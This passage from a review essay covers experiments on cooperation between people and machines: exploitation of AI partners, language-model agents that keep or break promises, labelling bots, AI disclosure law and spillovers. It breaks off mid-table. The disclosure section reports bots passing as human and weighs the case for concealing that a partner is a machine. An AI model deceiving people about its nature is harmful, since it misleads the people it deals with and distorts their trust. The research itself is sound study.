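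### If the machine loses nothing

One reply to these findings is that taking from a machine that loses nothing is not a moral failing. Karpus and colleagues accept that it may often be rational to exploit an AI that has no feelings. The payoffs in the Trust game strengthen this argument. When the second player defects against a person, the two people's combined earnings fall from 140 points to 100. If the partner is a machine whose points go to nobody, defecting raises the total that people earn from 70 to 100. Someone who cared equally about everyone's earnings would therefore cooperate with the person and defect against the machine. On this view, Americans who felt no guilt about exploiting an AI were not making a mistake.

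The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues supports part of this reply, because people treated machines much better when a person stood to gain. But it also shows how easily the reply becomes an excuse, since people who did not know where the money went tended to assume what suited them. Outside the laboratory, machines that nobody owns or relies on are rare. In repeated games, participants at Universitat Jaume I took advantage of an agent even though it played for someone else, which the reply cannot justify.

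People sometimes act as if a machine's losses matter. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports on experiments in which more than 6,000 participants could give up money to punish an unfair partner. They punished machines as often as people. If a machine cannot be hurt, punishing it achieves nothing unless the punishment changes the machine's behaviour, affects someone behind it or relieves the punisher's anger. This suggests that when people hold back from exploiting other humans but not machines, they are responding to something besides who gets hurt, though it doesn't show that exploiting machines is wrong.

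Exploitation might also do harm later, even when nobody loses money at the time. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their dealings with people could become less cooperative. Their data show how this might happen. A first player in the Trust game gets 30 points by stopping. By cooperating, the player gets 70 if the second player cooperates too, and nothing otherwise. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only if at least 43% of second players return it. Americans returned it with 34% of AIs. At that rate a cooperating machine would average about 24 points, so a machine that learned to maximize its earnings would stop cooperating. In Japan, where the rate was 56%, the machine would average 39 points and keep cooperating.

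## Language-model agents that promise to cooperate

People often take advantage of cooperative machines that cannot talk to them. Messages can change this, but how the machine behaves afterwards also matters. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that students cooperated about as much with language-model agents told to be fair as with other students, but less with agents that always cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos found that when people played a game repeatedly with the same partner, one conversation before play raised cooperation with a chatbot from 49% to 84%.

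### Messages from a fixed list

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) showed that cheap talk could help people and machines cooperate well before chatbots could converse fluently. Their program, S#, switched between simple strategies, such as proposing a fair arrangement and punishing a partner who broke it. Each strategy had its own messages from a fixed list, so the messages S# sent usually matched its next move. S# also favoured strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal.

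In the final study, 66 people played repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people were paired with each other or with S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often. S# usually kept its commitments and rarely defected once both players had begun to cooperate, while many people broke their word or defected. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if people had been as reliable as S# in both respects.

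Participants did not know what they were playing with, so the study could not show whether messages also work when people know their partner is a machine.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each player sent the other two messages in their own words. If both cooperated, they earned 70 points each, and if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

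Half the students knew whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". The machines were agents based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and differed only in the character that their instructions described:

- Selfish agents cared only about their own points.
- Cooperative agents wanted both players to earn as much as possible.
- Fair agents wanted to earn points and cared about fairness, but put their own interests somewhat ahead of their partner's.

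The instructions did not tell any agent when to cooperate or whether to keep its promises. The table shows results for students who knew what their partners were, 144 for each kind of partner. Most of the figures come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024).

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements that students broke | Agreements that agents broke | Students' cooperation compared with human pairs (95% interval) | Gap in standard deviations |
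|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower (13.1 lower to 5.4 higher) | 0.11 |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 16.9 points lower (26.1 to 7.6 lower) | 0.52 |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower (35.8 to 17.3 lower) | 0.97 |

The cooperative agents never broke an agreement, yet students broke more than two thirds of their agreements with them. Students readily made agreements with every kind of partner, but how often they kept them varied widely. Multiplying the first two columns of percentages gives the share of rounds in which a student made an agreement and kept it: about 41% with another student, 38% with a fair agent, 26% with a cooperative one and 17% with a selfish one. These gaps are almost as large as the gaps in overall cooperation.

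Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. The average supports this, but the interval includes a penalty of up to 13 points. Students broke agreements with fair agents more often than agreements with people, but they also reached more agreements with fair agents, so cooperation was similar overall.

### The explanation from norms

According to Wang and colleagues, fair agents succeed because they behave like people. Many people are conditional cooperators even when they gain nothing by it, a pattern known as strong reciprocity. The fair agents came closest to this pattern. They usually cooperated, and experts who read the reasoning behind their broken promises found that the main motives were avoiding risk and avoiding unequal outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that students recognized a familiar kind of partner, came to believe that most people cooperate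 with such agents, and followed that descriptive norm.

To measure the norm, the researchers asked students after the game to estimate how often other participants had cooperated, and paid them for correct answers. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, 0.52 standard deviations above those of students with cooperative agents, 0.65 above those with human partners, and 1.37 above those with selfish agents. Students with cooperative agents were split over whether others would exploit the agents or return their kindness. Of all the questionnaire answers, these estimates were the most closely related to how much a student had cooperated.

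The estimates are weak evidence that a norm caused the cooperation. Students in human pairs had seen ten other participants choose, but students paired with agents had seen none, so they had to guess how others behaved. People commonly guess that others behave as they do. A student who cooperated for some other reason would report a high estimate, which would produce the same correlation.

The comparison with human pairs also fits the account poorly. Students with fair agents gave higher estimates of how common cooperation was than students with human partners did, but they did not cooperate more. Among students who estimated that 40–60% of others had cooperated, those with human partners cooperated considerably more than those with agents. If these estimates measure a norm, students followed it less closely with agents.

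The students' other answers suggest that people do not necessarily cooperate most with the machines they trust most. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the trustworthiness of cooperative agents at 2.4, fair agents at 1.5 and other students at −0.6. They also found the cooperative agents' messages clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'. But they thought the cooperative agents were less intelligent, and students who rated their agents as more intelligent tended to cooperate more. Perhaps some students thought a partner that always cooperated was naive and felt free to take advantage of it. Perceived intelligence cannot be the whole explanation, however, because students rated selfish agents as intelligent as fair ones but cooperated least with the selfish agents.

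### Do occasional broken promises help?

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve relating students' cooperation to how often the agents broke promises. On this curve, cooperation rises at first, then falls as broken promises become common. By the published coefficients, cooperation peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises, and is then at most about 6 percentage points higher than with agents that break none.

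The initial rise in this curve largely reflects the difference between cooperative and fair agents, since all the cooperative agents are at or near zero and nearly all the agents a little above zero are fair ones. The two groups also differed in their instructions and in what they wrote, so the curve does not show that breaking a promise makes people more cooperative. A better test would give agents the same character and wording, then randomly vary how often they broke their word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational.

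Fear of retaliation cannot explain the rise either. Students met a new partner every round, so an exploited agent could not punish the person responsible. The agents did see the results of their own earlier rounds, but any caution they learned from them affected someone else.

Occasional broken promises made defecting slightly more profitable. A student gained 10 points by defecting against a cooperator and 30 by defecting against a defector. After an agreement, defecting therefore gained 10 points against a cooperative agent but about 12 (0.904 × 10 + 0.096 × 30) against a fair one. If broken promises encourage people to cooperate, they must do so by changing how people see the agent or what they think is proper.

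The difference between fair and cooperative agents may partly reflect who took part. Among students who knew what their partners were, those with fair agents played in Xi'an, and everyone else played in Kunming. The researchers did not randomly assign students to cities, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the agents from differences between the two groups.

In the other half of the experiment, 576 students knew only that their partners might be people or machines, although on average they could tell which they had met. They cooperated 4.1 points more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.695). They also cooperated 6.3 points less with cooperative agents than with people, a difference that was significant in only one of the researchers' two tests. The students still cooperated about as much with fair agents as with people,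 but the advantage of fair agents over cooperative ones was much less clear, although Wang and colleagues describe their key results as unchanged in this setting.

### How playing again changes the incentives

When two players meet only once, a selfish person has no reason to keep a promise. Playing repeatedly with the same partner can give them a reason, but only if the partner responds to what they do.

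In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, two cooperators earned 30 points each in a round, and two defectors earned 17 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each person played seven games, and after every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

Suppose that a partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Defecting against this partner gains 37 − 30 = 7 points at once, but costs 30 − 17 = 13 points in each later round. If δ is the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating pays when

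13 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7

which means that δ must be at least 0.35. At 80%, a player can expect four more rounds and would lose 52 points on average to gain 7.

A partner that returns to cooperation more readily can also deter defection. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates again gains 7 points in that round but earns nothing in the next, instead of 30. There is an 80% chance of a next round, so the expected loss from it is 24 points.

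Defecting against a partner that always cooperates gains 7 points every round and carries no penalty. Repetition therefore protects a conditional cooperator but increases the total gain from exploiting an unconditional one.

The GPT-5.2 chatbot was a conditional cooperator. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, and its choices mostly resembled tit-for-tat. When it could not chat, it almost always punished a defection, and the punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average.

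### One conversation before play

Anwar and Georgalos started with 126 people who could chat with the AI. They later added a group that played without chat and another that played with human partners, bringing the total to 234.

| Partner and chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
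| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

Without chat, the chance to play again was often not enough to make people cooperate, although defecting usually cost them money. A statistical model of their choices suggests that about 40% followed a rule of always defecting. They may have underestimated how well the AI would respond to cooperation. Cooperating earns more on average than defecting if there is at least a 27% chance that the partner will cooperate until the other player defects, rather than defect throughout. People seem to have learned some of this from experience, because the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

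Conversation gave people the same information sooner. When chat took place only before a game, the AI stated a recognizable rule for its future choices in 98% of conversations and warned that it would punish defection in 96%. People then cooperated in about 92% of first rounds, compared with 58% without chat. Some may have felt bound by an agreement, while others may have just learned that exploiting the AI would leave them worse off. The experiment does not separate these effects because the same conversations contained both promises and threats.

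Chatting again before every round barely changed how often people cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that cooperation needed little repair because the AI rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first.

The 35-point increase is large and agrees with earlier studies of human pairs, but its exact size is uncertain because the groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group without chat played in Birmingham. Both laboratories recruited university students and used the same software, so the difference in location probably explains little of such a large increase.

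### The missing gap with human partners

Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty among people who could chat with their partner before every round. These people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person (p = 0.051). In the last three games the difference was only 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

They also conclude that communication removes the penalty, but their design cannot establish this. No pairs of people played without chat, so there may have been no penalty to remove. In an earlier experiment with similar games, people without chat cooperated with one another only 26% of the time, less than the 49% here with a silent AI. The figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier experiment sometimes misreported a player's choice, which makes cooperation harder.

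The groups with human partners also played in different cities from the groups with AI partners and had less time to chat. People had 40 seconds to chat with a person but 120 seconds with the AI, to allow for delays in the chatbot's replies.

People may have used different strategies with humans and with the AI, even though the averages were similar. In the statistical model, an estimated 40% of people played tit-for-tat with a human partner and none did with the AI, while 15% cooperated unconditionally with a human and 40% with the AI. But the two strategies look the same until the partner defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after any defection in the same game, so it is too early to conclude that people would let an AI exploit them.

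### Keeping promises and carrying out threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine messages from people and the AI, GPT-5.2, which sent nearly all of them. With chat before every round, people wrote only about 14 of the 558 messages that contained threats. The AI also made most of the promises in this comparison, which were to cooperate as long as the partner did. The result therefore mainly describes GPT-5.2, which kept its promises but often forgave defections it had threatened to punish.

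The chats between two people better show how people treat their own promises. People cooperated right after about 85% of the messages in which they committed to a choice. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, students who had agreed to cooperate with another student did so only 55% of the time. The experiments differed in country and payoffs, but the difference is consistent with people keeping their word more often when they will meet the same partner again.

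An agent seems able to keep its promises and still win as much cooperation as a person would. GPT-5.2 was the first to defect in fewer than 4% of the games in which it could chat, and S# usually did what it had proposed. Both could respond to a defection in later rounds, so they could be honest without being easy to exploit. The cooperative agents in the one-round games were just as honest but had no such protection. An agent that deals with each person only once might be protected if people's reputations followed them from one partner to the next, but none of these three experiments included reputations.

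## Telling people that a partner is a machine, and letting them choose

Two experiments point in different directions on whether an AI agent should tell people it is a machine. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found that people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, and that 50 rounds of play did not change this. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people chose their partners. Labelling the AI agents put people off them at first, but within ten rounds people chose the AI agents more often than they chose other people.

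### True and false labels in a repeated game

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either a person or a bot. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

The bots used S++, the learning algorithm that S# was built on, and could not send messages. S++ has a target payoff, which starts at what each player earns when both cooperate. It keeps its current strategy while it meets the target and tries others when it falls short. In practice, it rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional defections and punished persistent ones.

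People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% of rounds with other people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues plot the four conditions as curves without giving a rate for each, but these totals give rough averages if the label made the same 10-point difference for both kinds of partner.

| Partner | What participants heard | Participants | Estimated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | "Human" | 160 | 51% |
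| Person | "Human" | 170 | 46% |
| Bot | "Bot" | 188 | 41% |
| Person | "Bot" | 180 | 36% |

By these estimates, S++ got about 5 points more cooperation than a person did, but the "bot" label reduced cooperation by 10 points, so its advantage disappeared when people knew it was a machine.

Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with S++ held steady, a difference the averages don't show. Cooperation with openly labelled bots therefore started well below the level between people but had caught up by the end, and it might have moved ahead in a longer game.

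### Why 50 rounds did not help

In Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, Talal Rahwan, a senior author of the study, blamed prejudice: "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice." The early rounds suggest that there was another cause too. In round 1, the label made no significant difference, but in rounds 2 and 3, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed person who had made the same moves. They behaved much like the people in Karpus and colleagues' experiments who expected an AI to cooperate and then took advantage of it. Someone who defects for that reason correctly expects the bot to cooperate, so more experience of its cooperation won't necessarily change their mind.

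Defecting was probably still a poor strategy, because people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). The researchers told another 190 people that the data suggested they would be better off treating the bot like a human, but this advice made little difference to how they played.

The bots' learning may have made things worse. As people defected, the target payoff of S++ fell, and it fell further for bots honestly labeled as bots. With a lower target, S++ does less to reach mutual cooperation. A person who started out wary of a bot could therefore make it less cooperative, which would seem to justify the wariness. Each participant had only one partner, so nobody could compare a bot with a person.

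The penalty also appears with language models. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that fairness, trust and cooperation fell when people knew that ChatGPT was making their partner's decisions. They found no such drop among people who were unsure whether they faced a person or a model. This roughly matches Wang and colleagues' results for students who knew only that their partners might be machines. Leaving people unsure therefore seems to avoid the penalty without an outright lie, but it makes it harder for them to learn how machines behave.

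### Choosing between a person and an AI

Jiang and colleagues recruited 975 people in Britain and the United States for three studies, which all used the same game. Each round involved one "selector", who had 10 points, and two "candidates":

1. The selector sent both candidates the same question, and each wrote a reply that all three players could read.
2. The selector gave the 10 points to one candidate or kept them. The experimenters tripled any points given, so the chosen candidate received 30.
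3. Without knowing the selector's choice, each candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return if chosen.
4. All three players saw all the decisions, including what the other candidate would have returned.

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were AI agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experimenters gave these agents the rules but no instructions on strategy. They also formed new trios every round and kept everyone anonymous, so selectors could learn what people or AI agents were generally like but could not track any one candidate from round to round.

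The AI agents were much better partners. In the first study they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people, and kept more closely to their promises. They were also easy to spot because their replies were about two and a half times as long as people's. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked the more profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Even in the second half of the game, the actual selectors did so in only 63% of rounds.

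| Labels and stage of the game | Chose an AI | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, all 9 rounds | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Labels, first 2 of 10 rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Labels, last 5 of 10 rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| No labels, last 9 of 18 rounds | 50% | 41% | 9% |

These figures understate how far preferences moved, because random pairing often offers no choice between a person and an AI agent. Both candidates are people in about 22% of rounds, and both are AI agents in another 22%. When one candidate was a person and the other a labelled AI agent, the agent was probably chosen about a third of the time at the start and about 60% of the time in the second half.

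Selectors were reluctant to choose AI agents early on, even though they expected them to return more than people would (13.7 points versus 12.1 in the first two rounds with labels). The evidence for both the initial bias and its reversal is fairly thin, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.045 from 15 groups, but the pattern appeared again in the 18-round study.

In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues found that, without labels, selectors credited people with the AI agents' generosity and blamed the AI agents for people's selfishness. By the last round of the first study, selectors expected 13.7 points from people, who actually returned 9.7. With labels, they ended the second study expecting 18.2 points from AI agents and 13.4 from people, though they still underestimated the AI agents by nearly 2 points. Compared with making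 the best choice, selectors lost 3.9 points a round without labels and 2.7 with them.

Even without labels, selectors learned to choose AI agents more often than people in the second half of the 18-round game. But they also kept their points more often than they had earlier, especially if their predictions had been inaccurate. With labels, selectors who turned away from people mostly switched to AI agents and continued to invest.

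### The people who lost business to AI

Jiang and colleagues found little sign that competition from generous machines made people more generous. When the AI agents had no labels, human candidates returned about as much as candidates in all-human groups, and selectors chose them about as often. When labels led selectors to choose people less often, human candidates returned less too. Returning less kept their earnings steady over ten rounds, but it could not work for long, because a selector does better to keep the 10 points than to invest them with someone who returns fewer. In the 18-round game, human candidates earned less in the second half, with or without labels.

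The human candidates' reluctance to compete makes sense given the rules. Nobody had an individual reputation, so generosity was a public good: a generous candidate improved selectors' opinion of people in general, and other candidates got most of the benefit. In the 10-round game with labels, selectors chose people more often in groups where people returned more (a correlation of 0.62), but no single candidate had much reason to be the first to return more.

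A better deal for selectors can also leave people as a whole worse off. When a selector invests with a person, the two share 30 points, but with an AI agent, people receive only the 19 or so points that the agent returns, unless someone collects the rest on its behalf.

People also do not always choose the partner that earns them the most. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 301 people play a coin-collecting game with an AI agent and then decide whether to play again with the same agent or alone. How warm and competent the agent had seemed predicted this decision better than the score did. A company could therefore get people to choose its agent by making it seem friendly, even if they earned no more with it.

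### What could explain the different results

More time to learn cannot by itself explain the difference, because people came to prefer GPT-4o within ten rounds but did not warm to S++ in 50. The selectors did have much better information, though. They met new candidates every round, saw what both would have returned, and, when candidates were labeled, could attribute each result to people or to AI. Someone playing S++ saw only how a single partner responded to their own moves.

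Selectors could also use what they learned. If they still disliked dealing with an AI agent, they could see roughly how many points that dislike lost them, and they could switch. People can often do the same outside the laboratory, for example when they decide whom to include in a deal. Participants in the prisoner's dilemma could not leave, so they could act on a dislike of bots only by defecting.

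The two games also have different incentives. A selector who learns that AI agents are generous earns more by trusting them, while a player who learns that a bot will cooperate in the next round can earn more in that round by defecting.

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. In its repeated trust games, people at first trusted AI and humans equally but later invested more with AI. So the investor's role may be enough to produce a preference for AI, even without a choice between candidates in every round. Participants were also more willing to keep investing in an AI after a loss, and learned less from its failures. That helps a reliable machine recover from a mistake, but it could also make people slower to notice when a machine is unreliable.

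The machines also differed. S++ adjusted to bad treatment, whereas the GPT-4o agents had no information about earlier rounds and stayed generous no matter how often selectors passed them over. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers could rerun the repeated prisoner's dilemma with labels and let people leave their partners.

### The case for concealment, and its costs

Hiding that a partner is a machine can help the people it deceives. The participants who thought S++ was human cooperated more, and people who cooperated more tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians out of sight so that the jury's prejudices cannot affect its choice. They admit the comparison is imperfect because blind auditions are fairer to musicians, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine.

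They also argue that the people who deal with the machines should make the decision. But a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of occasional deception. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University, told Scientific American that people should at least be able to find out afterwards. That would also let them learn from the encounter, though a bot would then be unlikely to fool the same person again.

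Concealing that a partner is a machine does harm beyond the deception itself. Concealment works as well for selfish machines as for generous ones, and people who cannot tell machines from humans cannot learn which to avoid. It also distorts people's beliefs about one another. Selectors who did not know which candidates were AI agents ended up trusting people too much. Participants also suspected humans of being bots. After the first study, 55% of those in all-human groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, compared with 83% in mixed groups.

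Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how long people will deal with the machines. In a single short encounter, it may reduce cooperation without teaching people anything. Over many encounters, it lets people learn which partners to trust, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this can take fewer than ten rounds when feedback is clear. The case for concealment is therefore weak when people will meet the machines repeatedly.

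### What the law requires

The European Union now usually requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies have had to build this disclosure into AI systems that interact directly with people since 2 August 2026. People must be told by the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

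The European Commission (2026) states in its guidelines on these rules that AI agents that negotiate, make bookings or conclude contracts must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Disclosing whom an agent acts for may reduce the machine penalty, since von Schenk and colleagues found that people treat a machine better when they know a person will receive its earnings.

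The guidelines settle several practical questions:

- One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but riskier uses such as financial advice are likely to need reminders. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.
- A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does a vague word like "assistant".
- The exception for obvious cases applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt.
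- No notice is necessary when a person properly reviews and sends what an AI has drafted, or when AI agents deal only with one another.
- Researchers can still conceal an AI system built solely for scientific research, subject to the usual ethical standards.

The European Commission says one purpose of the duty is to help people calibrate their trust. Jiang and colleagues' experiments support this aim, but the participants choosing partners also saw how every candidate behaved. A customer who learns that a negotiator is an AI, but never learns whether it offered a good deal, lacks the feedback that made the label useful in those experiments.

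American disclosure rules vary by state. By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Maine's law, which covers trade with consumers, requires a clear notice whenever a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human (Maine Legislature, 2025). California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human since January 2026 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The state's broader bot law covers sales and elections but, unlike Maine's, applies only when someone hides a bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive people about the content of its messages (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). A seller whose bot passed as human but told customers nothing false might not break it.

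## Whether dealing with a bot changes how people treat the next person

People who have learned to cooperate with a bot, or to take advantage of one, may carry that behaviour into their next encounter with a person, an effect called a spillover. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found two kinds. People cooperated more with a new person if their previous partner had been cooperative, whether they thought that partner was a bot or a human. But they cooperated less with the new person if they thought the previous partner was a bot, regardless of how it had played. The second effect also appeared in a stricter experiment, though it was smaller, and it may mean only that dealing with a bot encourages later cooperation less than dealing with a person does.

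### Two partners in a row

Harrell and Traeger recruited 4,171 American adults for two preregistered online experiments. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten rounds with another.

The first partner was always a program, which the experimenters described as either a robot or another participant. It always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or chose at random. The second partner was a real person, and the experimenters said so. (In about 4% of cases nobody was free, and a program secretly filled in.)

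This design separates a strategy spillover, caused by how the first partner played, from a label spillover, caused by what people thought that partner was. Harrell and Traeger call these "behavioral" and "emotional" spillovers, but their data only partly support emotion as the explanation for the second.

### What carried over

The results are odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so someone who cooperates half the time has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 0.48 changes those odds to 0.48, which means cooperating 0.48/1.48 = 32% of the time. The table converts each result this way, assuming the comparison group cooperates 50% of the time.

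| First partner | Comparison | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a bot | Labelled a person | 0.48 (50% → 32%) | 0.74 (50% → 43%) |
| Played tit-for-tat | Chose at random | 3.11 (50% → 76%) | 1.93 (50% → 66%) |
| Always cooperated | Chose at random | 1.86 (50% → 65%) | 1.60 (50% → 62%) |
| Always defected | Chose at random | No clear difference at first | 1.05 (50% → 51%) at first |

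The 95% intervals for the bot label are 27% to 39% in Study 1 and 39% to 47% in Study 2. For a person who would otherwise cooperate 70% of the time, the label lowers that rate to 53% in Study 1 and 63% in Study 2. The gap between group averages would be smaller, because some people cooperate or defect nearly all the time and a change in their odds hardly affects what they do.

The first partner's strategy seemed to matter about as much whether that partner was labelled a bot or a human. Neither study found a significant difference between the labels. Such tests are not very sensitive, but they would probably have detected a difference if only the behaviour of partners labelled human had carried over. Bots can therefore pass on cooperative habits, at least for a few rounds.

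Multiplying the odds ratios gives the combined effect of the two spillovers. If people cooperated half the time after meeting a supposed human who chose at random, they would cooperate about 60% of the time after meeting a tit-for-tat bot in Study 1, and about 59% in Study 2. The tit-for-tat bot thus left people more cooperative than a supposed human who chose at random did, but less cooperative than a supposed human who also played tit-for-tat.

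### Why the second study is the better guide

In the second game of Study 1, both players came from the same condition, so two people who had just faced a defecting bot could play each other and confirm each other's low expectations. Study 2 paired people regardless of their earlier partners, which probably explains part of the drop in the estimates. Study 1 is closer to an office where everyone has spent the morning with the same bot, and Study 2 is closer to a chance meeting between strangers.

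Harrell and Traeger also found that people in Study 1 who had started with a bot were less sure that their second partner was "a real person", by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. If they cooperated less because they suspected their partner was another bot, this was an ordinary label effect and not a spillover. Adjusting for suspicion did not change the main results, but people gave these ratings after the last round, so a partner's selfish play may have caused the suspicion. In Study 2, the bot label made no significant difference to suspicion, yet people who had started with a bot still cooperated less.

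Random assignment was also weaker in Study 1 than in Study 2, which assigned people individually. In Study 1, the experimenters assigned whole sessions of about 50 people to a condition, so each of the eight conditions had only about five sessions. The published models account for repeated choices by the same person and for pairs, but not for sessions, so the intervals for Study 1 are probably too narrow.

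The benefits of a cooperative first partner faded quickly in Study 2. They were no longer detectable by round 3 if the partner had always cooperated, or by round 5 if it had played tit-for-tat. People whose first partner had always defected started the second game normally, but from round 4 to the end they cooperated less than those whose partner had chosen at random.

The game may explain this difference. One player can end mutual cooperation by defecting, but ending mutual defection takes both players. Someone who arrives ready to cooperate will soon give up if the partner defects, while someone who arrives distrustful can stay distrustful whatever the partner does. In Study 1, where both players had met the same kind of partner, the benefit of tit-for-tat did not fade.

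### How much empathy explains

Harrell and Traeger suggest that people feel less empathy for a bot and that this carries over into their next encounter. In Study 2, they asked participants how compassionate they felt towards their first partner and how hard they were trying to see things from its point of view. Participants answered after learning whether the partner was a bot but before playing, so the partner's behaviour could not affect their answers.

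People who expected a bot scored 0.91 points lower on the combined empathy scale, and each additional point was associated with 12% higher odds of cooperating with the second partner. Adding empathy to the model moved the odds ratio for the bot label from 0.74 to 0.82. At a baseline cooperation rate of 50%, that reduces the drop in cooperation from 7.5 to 5 percentage points, so empathy accounts for about a third of the effect.

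Even a third may be an overestimate. The experimenters randomly assigned the label but not the empathy, and kind people may both feel more empathy for any partner and cooperate more with everyone. Harrell and Traeger did not measure how empathetic people were beforehand. They did measure empathy towards the second partner, which would test more directly whether the feeling carries over, but their analysis of the mechanism uses only the scores for the first partner.

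Kim and McGill propose a different mechanism in *AI-induced dehumanization*. When a machine shows social and emotional skills, people think it has a humanlike mind. This changes how they see actual people, particularly employees, and the title suggests that the change is for the worse.

The two accounts imply different effects as machines become more humanlike. If the problem is a lack of empathy, a warm and expressive AI agent should do less harm than a plain bot, which Harrell and Traeger think is possible. If the problem is that people come to see humans and machines as more alike, such an agent could do more harm. Harrell and Traeger's bot made choices but was shown only as a picture of a robot, so their results cannot establish which account is right for AI agents that hold conversations.

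### What the comparison leaves open

No group in these experiments played the second game without a first partner, so the label spillover could mean that dealing with a bot makes people less cooperative or that dealing with a supposed human makes them more cooperative. If the second explanation is right, a company that replaces a receptionist with a bot loses the benefit of human contact, but one that replaces a paper form probably doesn't.

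People who started with a bot also switched to a different kind of partner, while the rest went from one supposed human to another. Harrell and Traeger acknowledge that the switch itself might have made people cautious, since a human may seem harder to predict than a bot.

The models for the second game hold constant how much each person cooperated in the first, to allow for differences in character. This creates another difficulty, because the bot label had already lowered cooperation in the first game. Suppose that half of people would cooperate in eight rounds out of ten with a human and six with a bot, and the other half in six rounds with a human and four with a bot. Among people who cooperated six times, those who had a bot all come from the more cooperative half, and those who had a "human" from the less cooperative half. Comparing them makes the bot look less harmful than it was.

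As in the regression by Mutzner and colleagues, the adjustment also removes any part of the effect that works through habit. Both problems probably make the models understate the label spillover and may also hide some of the early harm from partners that always defected. Because partners were assigned at random, an unadjusted comparison of cooperation in the second game would have avoided both problems.

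The experiments also provide little evidence about how long either spillover lasts. Participants took about 10 minutes on average to finish Study 1 and 13 to finish Study 2, and they played the same game on the same screen throughout. An effect that lasts from one game to the next may still fade within hours.

### Unfair algorithms and later punishment

Unfair treatment by a machine seems to make people less willing to act against an unfair person. In four experiments, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025, *AI-induced indifference*) had an AI or a human give participants an unfair share of money or tasks, which the participants could not refuse. Participants then decided whether to give up some of their own reward to punish a person who had behaved unfairly.

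| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair human | Punished after an unfair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% |
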